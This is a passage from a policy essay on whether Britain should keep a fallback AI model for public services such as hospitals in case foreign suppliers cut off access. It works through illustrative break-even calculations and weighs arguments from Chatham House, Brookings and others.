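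Bargaining power is the hardest option to assess. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) lists four approaches for such countries, including specialising in one part of the AI supply chain. Testing is one area in which Britain might specialise. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the AI Security Institute (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). Burnham has since offered other countries the institute's expertise.

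That offer may earn goodwill, but Britain can hardly threaten to withhold its expertise, because refusing to share what it knew about a dangerous model would put its own hospitals at risk too. The record with Washington is mixed, since American officials refused Britain an exemption in June but reportedly restored the institute's early access to models in October. Being useful may win exceptions for a few trusted organisations, but it would not help if a supplier went bankrupt.

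### An illustrative break-even calculation

A fallback costs money every year, and nobody has published the figures needed to decide how much Britain should spend on one. The example below uses made-up figures to show how the decision works. On average, a fallback pays for itself if:

*yearly chance of a cut-off × loss it would cause × share of the loss prevented > yearly cost of the fallback*

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost the country £2 billion, roughly a quarter of one day's national output. If the fallback prevented 30% of the loss, it would be worth up to 10% × £2 billion × 30%, or £60 million a year. In the next table, the loss stays at £2 billion and the other two figures change.

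| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Fallback prevents 10% of the loss | Prevents 30% | Prevents 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £4 million | £12 million | £24 million |
| 5% | £10 million | £30 million | £60 million |
| 10% | £20 million | £60 million | £120 million |
| 20% | £40 million | £120 million | £240 million |

The largest figure is sixty times the smallest, and experience does little to narrow the range. In the four years since ChatGPT's release, no foreign order appears to have stopped a model that British public services had come to depend on. But even if the chance of such an order were 20% a year, there would still be about a 41% chance of four years without one.

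Planners can do more about the share of the loss prevented. If a cut-off lasted 18 days, as in June, and the loss built up evenly, a fallback that did half the work but took a week to start would help on 11 days and prevent about 31% of the loss. If staff could switch within a day, it would prevent 47%, and the justified spending would rise from about £61 million to £94 million a year. A better model that did 60% of the work but still took a week to start would prevent only 37%. If the hospital needed three weeks to check the fallback, it would prevent none of the loss, however good it was. Rehearsals may therefore be a better use of money than a stronger model.

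That holds for short interruptions. In one lasting six months, the quality of the model would matter much more than a week's delay. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a two-week cut-off costing £200 million and a 1% chance of a six-month one costing £10 billion. The average yearly loss would be £20 million from the short cut-off and £100 million from the long one. A fallback that prevented 30% of both losses would be worth £36 million a year, and five-sixths of that would come from the six-month cut-off, the event people know least about.

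The formula also applies to larger plans. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the government's plan at £1.1 billion, the same sum as June's AI Hardware Plan. Spread over five years, that is £220 million a year. If the chance of a cut-off is 10% and the plan would prevent 30% of the loss, it would break even as insurance only if a cut-off cost £7.3 billion. On the same assumptions, the £20 billion that technology chiefs want would break even only if a cut-off cost about £133 billion, or roughly 4% of a year's national output.

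Those plans are also meant to create companies and jobs, so their value as insurance need not justify all the spending. But their supporters then have to show that the companies and jobs will appear. A government might also reasonably pay more than the average loss to protect an emergency department, as households do when they insure a house against fire.

### Would the money go further elsewhere?

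In its July paper, Chatham House warned against "rickety national silos" of technology and said Britain should not try to build more computing than the United States or China. Money is limited, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular. It also argued that energy, grid connections, factories and laboratories will limit what Britain gains from AI more than the choice of models will, which would mean that a new grid connection could do more for the economy than a British model.

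This is a good argument against a programme that gives a little money to every layer of the industry, but a weaker one against keeping an existing open-weight model ready for a few services. The Council for Science and Technology's question about where dependence is acceptable would help ministers keep the list of services short. Three weeks without a supplier would be tolerable for a council that uses AI to draft leaflets, but not for an emergency department that has planned its staffing around an AI tool.

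### The cost of weaker tools

A government that wanted British models to succeed might make hospitals use them every day, but that could take up more of doctors' time than the cut-off would. In another illustrative calculation, a hospital produces 200 summaries a day, and doctors need two extra minutes to correct each one from the weaker British model. The corrections take nearly seven hours a day, or about 24,000 hours over ten years. If the hospital instead used the better model and lost it once for 18 days, with doctors spending 15 extra minutes on each record, the interruption would take 900 hours, so using the weaker model throughout would take about 27 times as much of their time.

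There is still a case for keeping the weaker model in reserve, but ai@cam's objection to unused fallbacks also applies, because staff forget how to run them and nobody notices their faults. The hospital could run its fallback in the background on one record in twenty while doctors keep reading the better summary, so no patient would depend on the weaker model. That would produce ten comparisons a day, or 3,650 a year. The council's proposed trials could work this way.

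### Foreign chips under a British model

A British fallback would probably run on American-designed chips made in Taiwan, so critics can fairly say that it would not be fully sovereign. *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), from the government's advisory Council for Science and Technology, makes six recommendations on training designers, financing companies and giving them access to infrastructure and technology. Those steps would not remove the need for foreign factories.

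The best reply is that installed chips would keep working for years after a ban on sales. A hospital or data centre can also buy spares in advance. With the fallback, the loss would be gradual instead of sudden, and Britain could use those years to find other chips or settle the dispute.

### Must Europe follow America?

Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, thinks Europe will have to follow the United States' lead. He explained why in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), a September interview in which he also called for urgent regulation. Recent events support his prediction. In late June, within weeks of the order that had cut off its cybersecurity agency, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of everything from minerals to AI models. France had initially opposed joining.

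Japan and South Korea are also among the initiative's 24 signatories. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that middle powers follow Washington by default when they have not built a complementary framework of their own. On this view, Europe follows partly because it has prepared no alternative, which makes its position look less inevitable.

Britain could follow America on safety rules, buy American models and still keep a downloaded model in reserve. Even those whom IPPR describes as accepting dependence should want this, since a customer who can manage elsewhere for a while usually gets better terms. Terms agreed without a fallback have not proved very reliable. According to Chatham House, the Technology Prosperity Deal was reportedly on hold by July 2026. Britain would still depend on Washington, but a modest fallback would let its negotiators spend weeks on the next dispute while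 hospitals kept working.
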